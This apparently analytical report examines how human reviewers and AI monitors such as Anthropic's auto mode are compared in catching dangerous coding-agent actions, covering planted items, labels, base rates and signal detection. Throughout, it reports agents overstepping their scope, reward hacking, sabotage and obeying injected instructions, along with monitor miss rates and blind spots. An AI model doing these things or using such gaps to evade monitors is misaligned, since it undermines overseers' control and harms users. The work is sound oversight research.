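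The grading may also be biased, because a grading model that reasons like auto mode's classifier may overlook the same harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. But to account for the whole gap, the grader would have to miss about 62% of the serious harm in auto mode sessions and none in manual ones, which seems unlikely. Someone who reads a risky command and knowingly approves it has accepted the risk, even if they never explicitly asked for the action. A grader that looked only for explicit requests would count the result as unintended harm. Sessions could also count as manually approved even though a user's standing rule had let the harmful command run without the user seeing it. Anthropic doesn't say how it handled either case.

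Anthropic could now make a better comparison by measuring harm in the same accounts before and after August, when it changed the default and many users moved to auto mode without deciding to. It could take a random sample of all sessions and use human graders who don't know which mode each session used. Enterprise accounts, where auto mode remained optional at first, could show whether harm was changing for other reasons.

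### Which doubts the field data remove

The real sessions are evidence against the objection that people performed badly only because the trial was artificial. Users in these sessions were working on their own projects, could investigate, and had something to lose, yet the manual sessions contained more serious harm than those in auto mode. This suggests that these advantages weren't enough to make manual approval as safe as auto mode, although the difference could also come from how sessions were flagged, how users chose a mode, or how harm was graded. The field data also reflect any harm that colleagues and later checks prevented, which a trial that scores one click can't measure.

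Other doubts apply to both the trial and the field data. Anthropic makes the monitor and defined what counted as dangerous in both. Neither dataset includes records that outsiders could check, a false-alarm rate for people or auto mode, or any indication of why people approved a harmful action.

Auto mode did better in both sources, but by different margins. Testers missed dangerous commands almost eight times as often as auto mode did, while serious harm was 2.6 times as common in manual sessions. A miss rate and a harm rate needn't match, since an agent rarely attempts anything dangerous and some bad actions do little damage. For a company estimating how much harm auto mode might prevent, the 2.6 ratio is the more relevant starting point, although the way Anthropic selected the sessions could have made it too large or too small.

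## How dangerous items are made and planted

Anthropic's auto mode missed 5.7% of the dangerous actions in one published test and 81% in another. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers obtained the actions and what they counted as dangerous. Human catch rates depend on the same choices, so the choice of items can determine much of the result of a comparison between people and AI monitors.

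### Where the items come from

The simplest way to plant a dangerous action is to replace the text of a harmless one, as Anthropic did in its trial. This lets researchers control exactly what participants see, but the rest of the session doesn't lead up to the new command. An agent normally has to find and read customer records before leaking them, and a swapped-in command appears without those steps. An attentive participant, or a monitor that reads the user's requests, may notice that the command has nothing to do with the task. Both would probably find a dangerous command harder to spot if it fitted the work.

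Researchers can make a dangerous item fit its surroundings better by scripting the whole session. In Yan's simulated day, the travel insurance comes up while the assistant is arranging a trip to the airport. But a script contains only the dangers its author thought of, and the author also decides which actions count as overreach rather than help.

Synthetic items are easy to produce in bulk. Anthropic tested auto mode on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, but could find only 52 real cases of overreach. If a language model writes the items, they will reflect the kinds of attack that model tends to generate, and a monitor built on a similar model may detect those unusually well.

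An agent may also refuse to propose the action being tested. *Ajar* (2026) compared several defences, including auto mode, which runs only inside Claude Code. To get auto mode's verdict on an action, the researchers first had to make Claude Code's agent propose it. They had to drop any action the agent wouldn't propose, so they scored auto mode on fewer items than the other defences. If agents tend to refuse the most blatant actions, the remaining ones will be subtler and the monitor will look worse than it is.

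Another approach is to give an agent vague requests and wait for it to overstep. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but unclear limits. The resulting mistakes fit the task because the agent makes them while doing it.

The number of mistakes then depends on the agent. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports that in a later run of the same requests, Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84. Each monitor judged only its own agent's mistakes, so their miss rates (54% and 93%, respectively) don't show which monitor is better. The wording of the requests also mattered, since the agents almost never overstepped when a request named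 the exact target.

Incidents from real use are the most realistic items, but they are scarce, and researchers can collect only the ones that somebody noticed.

### Auto mode's miss rates

Auto mode is the best case for seeing how much the items matter, because several groups have tested it on different ones:

| Dangerous actions | Who made or chose them | Published | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
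| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, after Anthropic strengthened the monitor | Apollo Research | August 2026 | 7% |
| Commands swapped into 1,053 testers' prompts | Not stated | August 2026 | 11% |
| 52 cases of overreach from real use | Anthropic | March 2026 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, later run with 24 out-of-scope actions | Claude Code's agent, labelled by the benchmark | November 2026 | 54% |
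| AmPermBench, only the actions that the classifier judged | Claude Code's agent, labelled by the benchmark | April 2026 | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | Claude Code's agent, labelled by the benchmark | April 2026 | 81.0% |

The rows differ in monitor version as well as in items, because Anthropic changed the monitor between March and August and the November run used a newer version still. Verdicts also vary when nothing changes. In the November run, auto mode missed 13 of 24 actions. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions on two further occasions, it missed 10 and then 16. Small gaps in the table therefore mean little. But a change of version is unlikely to explain the jump from 17% to 81%, because those two figures appeared within weeks of each other.

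Scoring explains part of that jump. Of the 253 actions that Ji and colleagues examined, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. They counted these edits as misses. This is the right way to measure what the whole product stops, and to compare auto mode with Claude Code's manual mode, which asks about most file edits. The 70.3% miss rate for the 160 actions the classifier reviewed is a better measure of how well it judges what it receives.

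The published 7% miss rate combines attacks that Anthropic had tuned auto mode to stop with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them, and Apollo tested it again. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of what it had previously missed and missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. If the unseen attacks had also started at a 12% miss rate, they would have ended at about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over.

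Who writes the items can also bias the results. The 1,000 synthetic leaks test one of auto mode's own rules, the ban on sending internal data outside. A developer who writes both the rules and the test is likely to think of the same dangers for both. Outsiders may have the opposite bias, since Apollo's job was to find failures and Ji and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test. The lowest miss rate came from the monitor's maker and the highest from people looking for its limits, as these biases would lead us to expect. It would be better for someone with no stake in either side to write the items from an agreed list of dangers, before anyone has seen how people or the monitor respond to them.

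### Labels that reviewers couldn't have guessed

Among the 160 AmPermBench actions that the classifier judged, auto mode blocked 29.7% of those labeled out of scope and 31.9% of the rest, so it was no more likely to block an action with that label than one without it. Yet in Anthropic's tests, the same product blocked most real overreach and only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

The labels explain much of auto mode's error rate. When a user asks for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose, the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules like this one, which appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool outputs. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions,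 auto mode's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. Switching to a stronger model did not bring a similarly consistent improvement.

The original approvals arguably still count as misses, because a colleague loses the files whether or not the reviewer knew the rule, and a careful reviewer could have refused until the user said whose files to delete. Similarly, Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name. But a reviewer who refuses every vague request will also block many legitimate actions. The 81% is useful evidence that auto mode doesn't protect users who leave their limits unstated, but much weaker evidence of how well it recognises an action that the user has clearly ruled out.

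A comparison with people on such items would be hard to interpret, because a paid participant who doesn't own the files would have to guess, just like the monitor.

Some benchmarks have written rules for what counts as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) allows an agent to mark an email as read without permission only if the agent also acts on the message, such as by replying to it or archiving it. An agent that opens an email to answer a question and marks it as read therefore violates the rule, though few people would mind or even notice. The rule is strict, but because it is written down, readers can see what the researchers counted and decide whether they agree.

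### Misses and disagreements

In the arm of Yan's study where people decided on every action, 88% approved the unrequested airport call. In the other two arms, 68 of the 75 people who saw the prompt (91%) allowed it. When nine out of ten people contradict the answer key on such a simple question, they probably disagree with the key.

One debatable label can help one side of a comparison and hurt the other. Relabelling the call as harmless would raise the catch rate of the people who decided on everything to about 68% and hardly change their false-alarm rate (from 5.9% to 6.4%). The model in Yan's study flagged the call along with the other overreach, so its false alarms would rise from 3 of 11 harmless actions to 4 of 12.

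Some approvals in the study were not disagreements of this sort. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. Those in the rule-writing arm later saw 56 prompts for actions they had ruled out, and approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or stopped paying attention, but it isn't possible to tell from Yan's data which happened.

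In the Scale X game, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays the user's shell profile, a file of settings for the command line. scalex.dev counts the command as a threat because some programmers store access keys in that file. Many don't, and for them the command is harmless. A player who approved it may have read it carefully and assumed that the file held no secrets, whereas on their own computer they would have known whether it did.

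Researchers can separate misses from disagreements by asking participants about their decisions afterwards. At the end of each session, Yan listed the actions that had gone ahead and asked whether the participant was fine with each one, hadn't wanted it, or wasn't sure. An approval the participant regrets looks like a miss, and one they stand by looks like a disagreement. Some people will defend a careless click, so this question probably undercounts misses. Independent experts could also label the items before the trial begins. If the experts disagree on an item, the researchers can report it separately or leave it out.

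Monitors can also disagree with a label. When the requests stated their limits, Codex's monitor rated the user's authorisation as low for 16 out-of-scope actions but still approved them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The benchmark counts these as misses, but a company that cares only about serious damage might accept them.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Even when everyone accepts the labels, the result depends on how hard the items are. Players' catch rate in the Scale X game was about 66%. It would have been 88% if the game had contained only openly destructive commands, and 65% if it had contained only commands that went beyond the agent's job.

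Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. It arises because a test usually detects severe disease more easily than mild disease, a problem the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to in 1978. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) define it as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity that depends on the patient or the disease. (Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.) Among 1,781 women, they found that the accuracy of the cervical smear test varied with age, the result of a virus test and the study setting.

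The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a pooled analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants. On a measure of accuracy that combines catches and false alarms, studies of women with symptoms scored 14 times higher than studies of women without symptoms. At a fixed false-alarm rate, that would be the difference between a test that catches 40% of ruptures and one that catches 90%.

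Some police officers judge whether a person has taken drugs, which is a closer parallel to reviewing commands. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory experiment that gave people different doses. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate at the lower dose. The experiment's headline accuracy figures came from people who had taken three or six times the usual amount.

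Anthropic's test used "clearly dangerous" commands, which should be easier to catch than subtle ones. Its testers missed most of them, so they would probably have done at least as badly with subtler commands. Auto mode would probably also have missed more, judging by its 17% miss rate on real overreach. Nobody knows which catch rate would have fallen further. The 89% may be a good estimate for blatant commands that no user requested, but we can't assume it holds for subtler ones.

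The same kind of danger can be easy or hard to spot depending on how much context is on the screen. Players of the Scale X game missed "npm run analyze" and two similar commands, whose harmful part appears only in the agent's history, 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that leak data or run untrusted code. Monitors also miss more when they lack context. A request to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier command. In the AmPermBench follow-up, nine models acting as monitors missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they knew the user's limits but couldn't see such outputs. With the outputs, they missed 4%.

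The choice of harmless items also affects difficulty. If researchers take dangerous actions from a list of attacks and harmless ones from an uneventful day's work, the two sets will be unusually easy to tell apart, because borderline cases, such as a harmless deletion that looks alarming, will be missing. Medical researchers call this a two-gate design, because sick and healthy people enter the study separately. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), note that experts discourage it as the main way to evaluate a test. They used it anyway in a study of hearing tests for children starting school, because hearing loss was so rare. Dangerous commands are also rare, so researchers who plant them have the same justification.

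Recruiting healthy controls separately doesn't always distort accuracy estimates seriously. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies of a rapid test, four of which had recruited separate healthy controls. Leaving out those four barely changed the overall accuracy. But with only five studies left, the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect.

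### Incidents that somebody noticed

Real incidents avoid the problems of invented ones, but they enter a test set only if somebody noticed them. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or where someone or something had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that an employee approved and that caused no visible problem.

A test set built only from dangerous actions that employees noticed can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose that an agent attempts 60 obvious dangerous actions and 40 subtle ones. The monitor misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones, so its true miss rate is 26%. Employees notice 50 of the obvious actions but only 10 of the subtle ones. If the monitor does equally well on noticed and unnoticed actions of each kind, it will miss 10 of the 60 actions in the test set, or 17%. The test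 would instead overstate the miss rate if the monitor were better at catching the actions people overlook than the ones they notice.

Researchers can't use such a set to measure people, because many of the cases are in it only because a person caught them. The police studies had a related flaw. One of them included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and who still looked impaired on a brief second check, so the evaluating officers never evaluated the drivers their colleagues would have let go.

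One remedy is to search ordinary records for incidents that nobody reported. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyses 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. Using real sessions also avoids the risk that an agent will recognise a staged scenario and behave differently. But a search for known kinds of misbehaviour will overlook unfamiliar ones. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that doesn't need a list of known kinds. It compares two groups of agent sessions and highlights actions that are unusually common in one of them, for a person to inspect. This should reveal some unfamiliar misbehaviour, but it wouldn't highlight misbehaviour that is equally common in both groups.

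The most reliable method is for people to review a random sample of all actions. This is very slow because most of the actions will be harmless.

### Natural and inserted mistakes

Planted items can be harder for people to find than natural ones, as OpenAI found two years before these trials. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared paid programmers with CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code. The programmers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some of the code contained bugs that other contractors had inserted, and some contained natural bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, even though they were more severe on average. The natural bugs were easier partly because a person had already spotted each one, as with Anthropic's 52 incidents.

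The choice of bugs seems to have affected the model's lead. Evaluators preferred model-written reviews to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. These figures are preferences rather than catch rates, so they give only a rough idea of how much the choice of bugs mattered.

The inserted bugs also affected models and programmers differently. McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to insert bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. This should have made the test harder for models. But most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same process, so CriticGPT, unlike the programmers, had been trained on very similar material.

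The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how hard it is to get natural and planted examples of the same behaviour. It contains 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating. It searched for implausible scores and words such as "exploit", and people then checked each case. METR also produced 1,505 runs by telling a model to misbehave, mostly by sabotaging its own work or refusing to do it properly.

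When METR allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the deliberate underperformance. Because the two groups involve different behaviour, the gap doesn't show that natural misbehaviour is easier to catch than prompted misbehaviour. METR had little success getting models to cheat by telling them to, and it found no natural examples of most kinds of deliberate underperformance. It says the prompted examples were often obvious and warns that real cases could be much subtler.

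Researchers could compare people with a monitor on METR's natural cases instead of inventing their own, but they would need to check the harmless labels first. METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless but didn't review, or roughly 490, have the wrong label. If a reviewer correctly flagged one of these runs, it would count as a false alarm.

### Signs of planting

A planted item may carry traces of how it was made, and a monitor can learn to detect those traces instead of the danger. METR had this problem when models it had told to sabotage a task mentioned the instruction in their reasoning. A monitor could have scored well just by looking for such remarks, which wouldn't appear in a real case. METR used another model to remove them. It also put the reasoning from ordinary runs through the same process, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which runs were sabotaged.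 One possible clue remained, because all the runs with prompted underperformance came from a single model, while the whole dataset covers 21 models.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether tampering leaves traces in code by training models to guess whether someone had tampered with a given piece. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did better. The traces were evidently faint but real, and today's monitors may be much better at detecting them.

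*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody separates the two signals. Qwen, a small language model, acted as an office assistant in 280 simulated cases. In 240 of them, the material it read contained instructions planted by an attacker, such as an order to send an email or delete a file. The other 40 contained no attack. Qwen obeyed the planted instructions in 141 cases and took no unsafe action in the remaining 99.

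Sinha trained a simple monitor on Qwen's internal activity before it acted, to distinguish the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. The monitor flagged every unsafe case, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which Qwen had resisted the attack. It mostly detected that an attack was present and was poor at predicting whether Qwen would obey.

A monitor's ranking score is the chance that it rates a random case of one kind above a random case of another, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Sinha's monitor scored 1.000 at telling resisted attacks from cases with no attack, but only 0.672 at telling obeyed attacks from resisted ones. After retraining on attacked cases alone, the same kind of monitor scored 0.763 on the second task, and a better one scored 0.853. Qwen itself scored only 0.615 when asked to predict from the text whether it would obey, although it recognised the attacks almost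 perfectly.

The same training produced different results with two other models. One monitor learned to predict unsafe actions but tended to rate attacked cases below clean ones, and the other learned both signals. Researchers therefore can't assume they know which shortcut a monitor has learned.

Auto mode's task is easier than that of Sinha's monitors because it sees the action the agent proposes. In Sinha's cases, a simple list of unsafe tools caught every bad action once the agent had proposed it. A trial with swapped text allows a similar shortcut. If the dangerous command is the only one unrelated to the user's request, a monitor that blocks anything off-topic will catch it, even if it can't detect dangerous commands. People can take this shortcut too, especially experienced participants who suspect that an odd prompt is a test.

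Researchers could check whether a monitor is responding to danger or to oddness by also planting harmless commands that are equally out of place, such as one that lists the files in an unrelated folder. If the monitor blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and 5% of the harmless ones, it is responding mainly to danger, but if it blocks 80% of the harmless ones, it is responding mainly to oddness.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses a stricter design. Each of its 40 test scenarios puts the same operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it, so a reviewer has to judge the context as well as the operation. A model that reviewed the cases directly got all four versions right in 22 scenarios, and the best method tested did so in 34. A trial with people could use the same design if each participant saw only one version of a scenario, since anyone who saw two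 would quickly spot what had changed.

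## How the rarity of danger changes the result

About a third of the commands in the Scale X game were threats, and 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, but a programmer at work may answer thousands of permission prompts without seeing a dangerous one. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, so a study that plants many dangerous items can make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. When danger is rare, a monitor may still catch the same share of dangerous actions, but almost all of its alarms can be false.

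### Telling skill from caution

In signal detection theory, every command gives a reviewer some amount of evidence of danger. Dangerous commands give more on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look ordinary. The reviewer blocks a command when the evidence passes their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from dangerous commands and the average from harmless ones, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it as

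d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, so a reviewer who blocks 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. Someone who blocks both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, whatever their catch rate. The criterion is minus the average of the same two z values. It is 0 for a reviewer who leans neither way and rises as they become more reluctant to block. The formulas assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread. If it doesn't, d′ will change somewhat even when only the criterion has moved.

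Anthropic's published rates for auto mode's two-stage monitor imply a d′ of about 2.9 for the quick filter alone and about 3.6 for the full monitor. The full monitor is better at recognising danger, but it misses more real overreach (17%, compared with 6.6%) because its criterion is stricter.

The formula fails when a reviewer catches everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the number of catches or false alarms and one case to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The model in Yan's study flagged all 7 cases of overreach and 3 of the 11 required actions, which gives it a corrected d′ of about 2.1. The participants who decided on every action have a d′ of about 1.8, so the model's perfect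 catch rate makes its lead look larger than it is.

### Why rarity should move the criterion

The payoff formula for the best criterion includes the base rate, so a sensible reviewer blocks less readily when danger is rare. The table shows the best a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 can do if misses and false alarms are equally bad:

| Base rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 39% | 74% | 13% |
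| 10% | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.03% |

This imaginary reviewer never gets tired or bored. At a base rate of 1%, it misses 95% of the dangerous commands because doing so minimizes its total number of mistakes. That is a bad policy if a miss does much more damage than a false alarm. If misses are 100 times as bad, the same reviewer at the same base rate should catch about 82% of dangerous commands and accept a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

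People can respond only to the base rate they expect or have experienced, which may differ from the rate the researchers calculate. In Anthropic's trial, a tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 harmless prompts had a session base rate of about 2%, far higher than is likely in real work. But until then the tester had seen no dangerous commands, like most programmers on most days. Planting a single dangerous command therefore reproduces the expectation of safety better than the session's base rate suggests.

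A monitor that judges each action separately does not adjust to how rare dangerous actions are, so adding a thousand harmless actions to the test leaves its catch rate unchanged.

This stops being true if the monitor is told the base rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewer's instructions included the cost of checking, the cost of errors, and an error rate for the writer. When the stated rate was accurate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, though it tended to check either all of them or none. When the stated rate was ten times too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the rate was correct.

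A monitor's input can also reveal the base rate without stating it. Auto mode reads the agent's earlier commands, so planting five attacks in one session might make it more likely to flag the fifth. Researchers can avoid this by submitting each dangerous action with a history that contains no other dangerous actions.

A developer can also change a language model's criterion, which stays fixed during a test only because nobody changes it. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), researchers made four models act more readily or less readily by training each to imitate an altered copy of itself, with no significant change in sensitivity.

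### What the prevalence experiments found

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of the prevalence effect in 2005. They asked people to find targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

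In a later experiment, reported in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58% of targets when half the images contained one and 40% when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 at the higher base rate and 2.4 at the lower one, so people could still tell targets from other images about equally well, but their criterion shifted and they became more reluctant to report a target.

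Wolfe and Van Wert found the same pattern in a simulated baggage search. When 98% of bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms instead of missing more targets. When the researchers varied the base rate over 1,000 trials, the criterion changed with it but d′ didn't, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010).

Training doesn't remove the effect. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with banned objects scarce in all but the fourth. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at detecting the objects in the fourth set and that some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. A study participant who has just worked through a batch full of threats will therefore not behave like a fresh one.

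Evidence from medicine is mixed. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence had little effect on radiologists in a laboratory. But they measured how well the radiologists ranked images by suspicion, which can stay the same even when the criterion changes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later put the same breast cancer images into ordinary clinical work and into a test with many cancers. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because radiologists who know they are taking a test may try harder.

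An email experiment is closer to reviewing an agent. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each participant 300 emails in a simulated clerical job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell faster as the rate approached zero. If permission prompts behave the same way, a trial with a 20% base rate is weak evidence of how well people would catch one dangerous command in thousands.

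The rarity of each kind of danger matters, as well as the rarity of danger overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes how players of the mobile game Airport Scanner looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People in a trial with many dangerous deletions could therefore still be poor at noticing the one command that leaks a password.

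A shift in criterion may not fully explain these misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search at base rates of 10% and 50%, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points to a simpler cause in some tasks, where people get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon. An undo button might let people correct some of these hasty responses, but it wouldn't help someone whose mind had wandered.

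### When rarity makes people see more danger

Rarity can also lead people to raise more false alarms. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when examples of a category become rarer, people expand the category to include things they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees real threats might start blocking harmless commands that look slightly odd.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested whether feedback determines if rare targets lead to more misses or more false alarms. People looked for a letter T among Ls, which appeared in 80% of images in one block and 20% in the other. In an experiment with 106 people who learned after each image whether they had been right, rarity led to more misses. In another with 98 people who got no feedback, false alarms rose, but misses didn't reliably change. Cox suggests that people without feedback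 worry that they are missing targets and lower their criterion for reporting one.

Feedback can't be the only reason people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students got no feedback in the main part, yet they missed more cancer cells when these were rare. But the researchers had told them the base rate before each block, so they didn't have to guess whether cancer cells were really rare. People's beliefs about the base rate seem to matter at least as much as feedback.

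Permission prompts usually don't tell users how common dangerous commands are, and a user who approves one may never find out. Someone who has come to trust an agent will probably show the prevalence effect, but a nervous newcomer could well behave like Cox's second group. A study that reports only catch rates can't distinguish these two responses, because a higher catch rate might come with many more false alarms.

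None of the comparisons of people reviewing AI agents deliberately varied the base rate. Yan's study did so by accident, because overreach made up 70% of the decisions for people who received only what the model passed on, compared with 39% for the others. The prevalence effect should have raised that group's catch rate, but the rate was slightly lower, perhaps by chance or because people relaxed when they knew a model was already checking.

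### How much of the testers' low score rarity could explain

A rough calculation can show whether a shift in criterion is enough to explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for its testers, so the calculation uses the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use as a substitute. It therefore combines samples that differ in almost every respect.

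| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yan's participants who decided on everything | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| The same people with a stricter criterion (predicted) | 47% | 3% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (borrowed) | 0.8 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 0.4% (from another test) | 3.9 |

If Yan's participants had kept the same sensitivity but become so reluctant to block actions that they blocked only 3% of harmless ones, they would still have caught about 47% of the dangerous ones. This reluctance would account for about 13 of the 46 percentage points between the two groups. The rest would have to come from lower sensitivity, which could reflect harder material, less skill or poorer attention.

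The borrowed figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Users reject prompts for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the agent to try another approach. In March, Anthropic gave a different figure, that users accepted 93% of prompts. If the testers' false-alarm rate were 7%, their d′ would be only about 0.4. But testers in someone else's environment had less reason to reject harmless prompts than users with opinions about their own code. If they rejected only about 0.2%, their d′ would match that of Yan's participants, and a difference in criterion alone would explain the gap. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often the testers denied ordinary prompts.

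Even a real difference in d′ needn't mean that individual testers were bad at recognising danger. If 23% of them read the command and performed exactly like Yan's participants, while the others approved everything, the group would block about 14% of dangerous commands and 1.4% of harmless ones. Its d′ would be about 1.1, although each reader had a d′ of 1.8. Averaging people with different criteria also lowers the group's d′. Researchers can't avoid the problem by calculating d′ for each person, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

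The same method applies to the fall in the testers' catch rate from about 17% to 5%. If only their criterion changed and their sensitivity stayed constant, a false-alarm rate of 3% early in the session should have dropped to about 0.5%. If false alarms stayed at 3%, testers late in the session were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. The lower catch rate is bad for safety either way, but the remedies differ. Reminding people of the stakes might lower their criterion, but it does little for people who can't tell the commands apart.

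### What rarity does to a monitor's alarms

Rarity leaves a fixed monitor's catch rate alone but changes what a block means. The share of blocks that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Take auto mode's catch rate of 89% from the trial and its false-alarm rate of 0.4% from the March test, and suppose that it reviews a million actions:

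| Base rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 34%, as in the Scale X game | 302,600 | 2,640 | 99% |
| 1% | 8,900 | 3,960 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 890 | 3,996 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 4,000 | 2% |

Nobody knows what share of actions are dangerous. If it is 1 in 10,000, auto mode would block about 45 harmless actions for every dangerous one it blocks. For half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 250 harmless actions to about 1 in 11,000. Improving the catch rate to 100% would hardly help. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about network intrusion detection, pointing out that attacks are so rare among ordinary events that the false-alarm rate limits what a detection system can do.

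The same arithmetic applies to people. At the rates Yan measured, a person reviewing those million actions would block 60 dangerous ones and about 59,000 harmless ones, so roughly one block in a thousand would be correct.

Current tests of agent monitors often hide the problem by including many dangerous cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failing agents reached a precision of 97% to 99%, but 144 of the 165 sessions it judged were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

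*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports how the share of correct alerts falls as attacks become rarer. One detector had an 88% chance of rating a random attacked session above a random harmless one, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. The false-alert rate also depended on the choice of harmless sessions, since the detector flagged 12% of ordinary ones but 39% of those chosen to look suspicious.

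Human auditors do no better when their sensitivity is low. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people read records of research done by AI and estimated the chance that the AI had sabotaged it. If estimates of at least 50% count as flags, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones, a d′ of about 0.5. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors behaved the same way, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. The paper cautions that they might behave differently, as the prevalence effect would lead one to expect.

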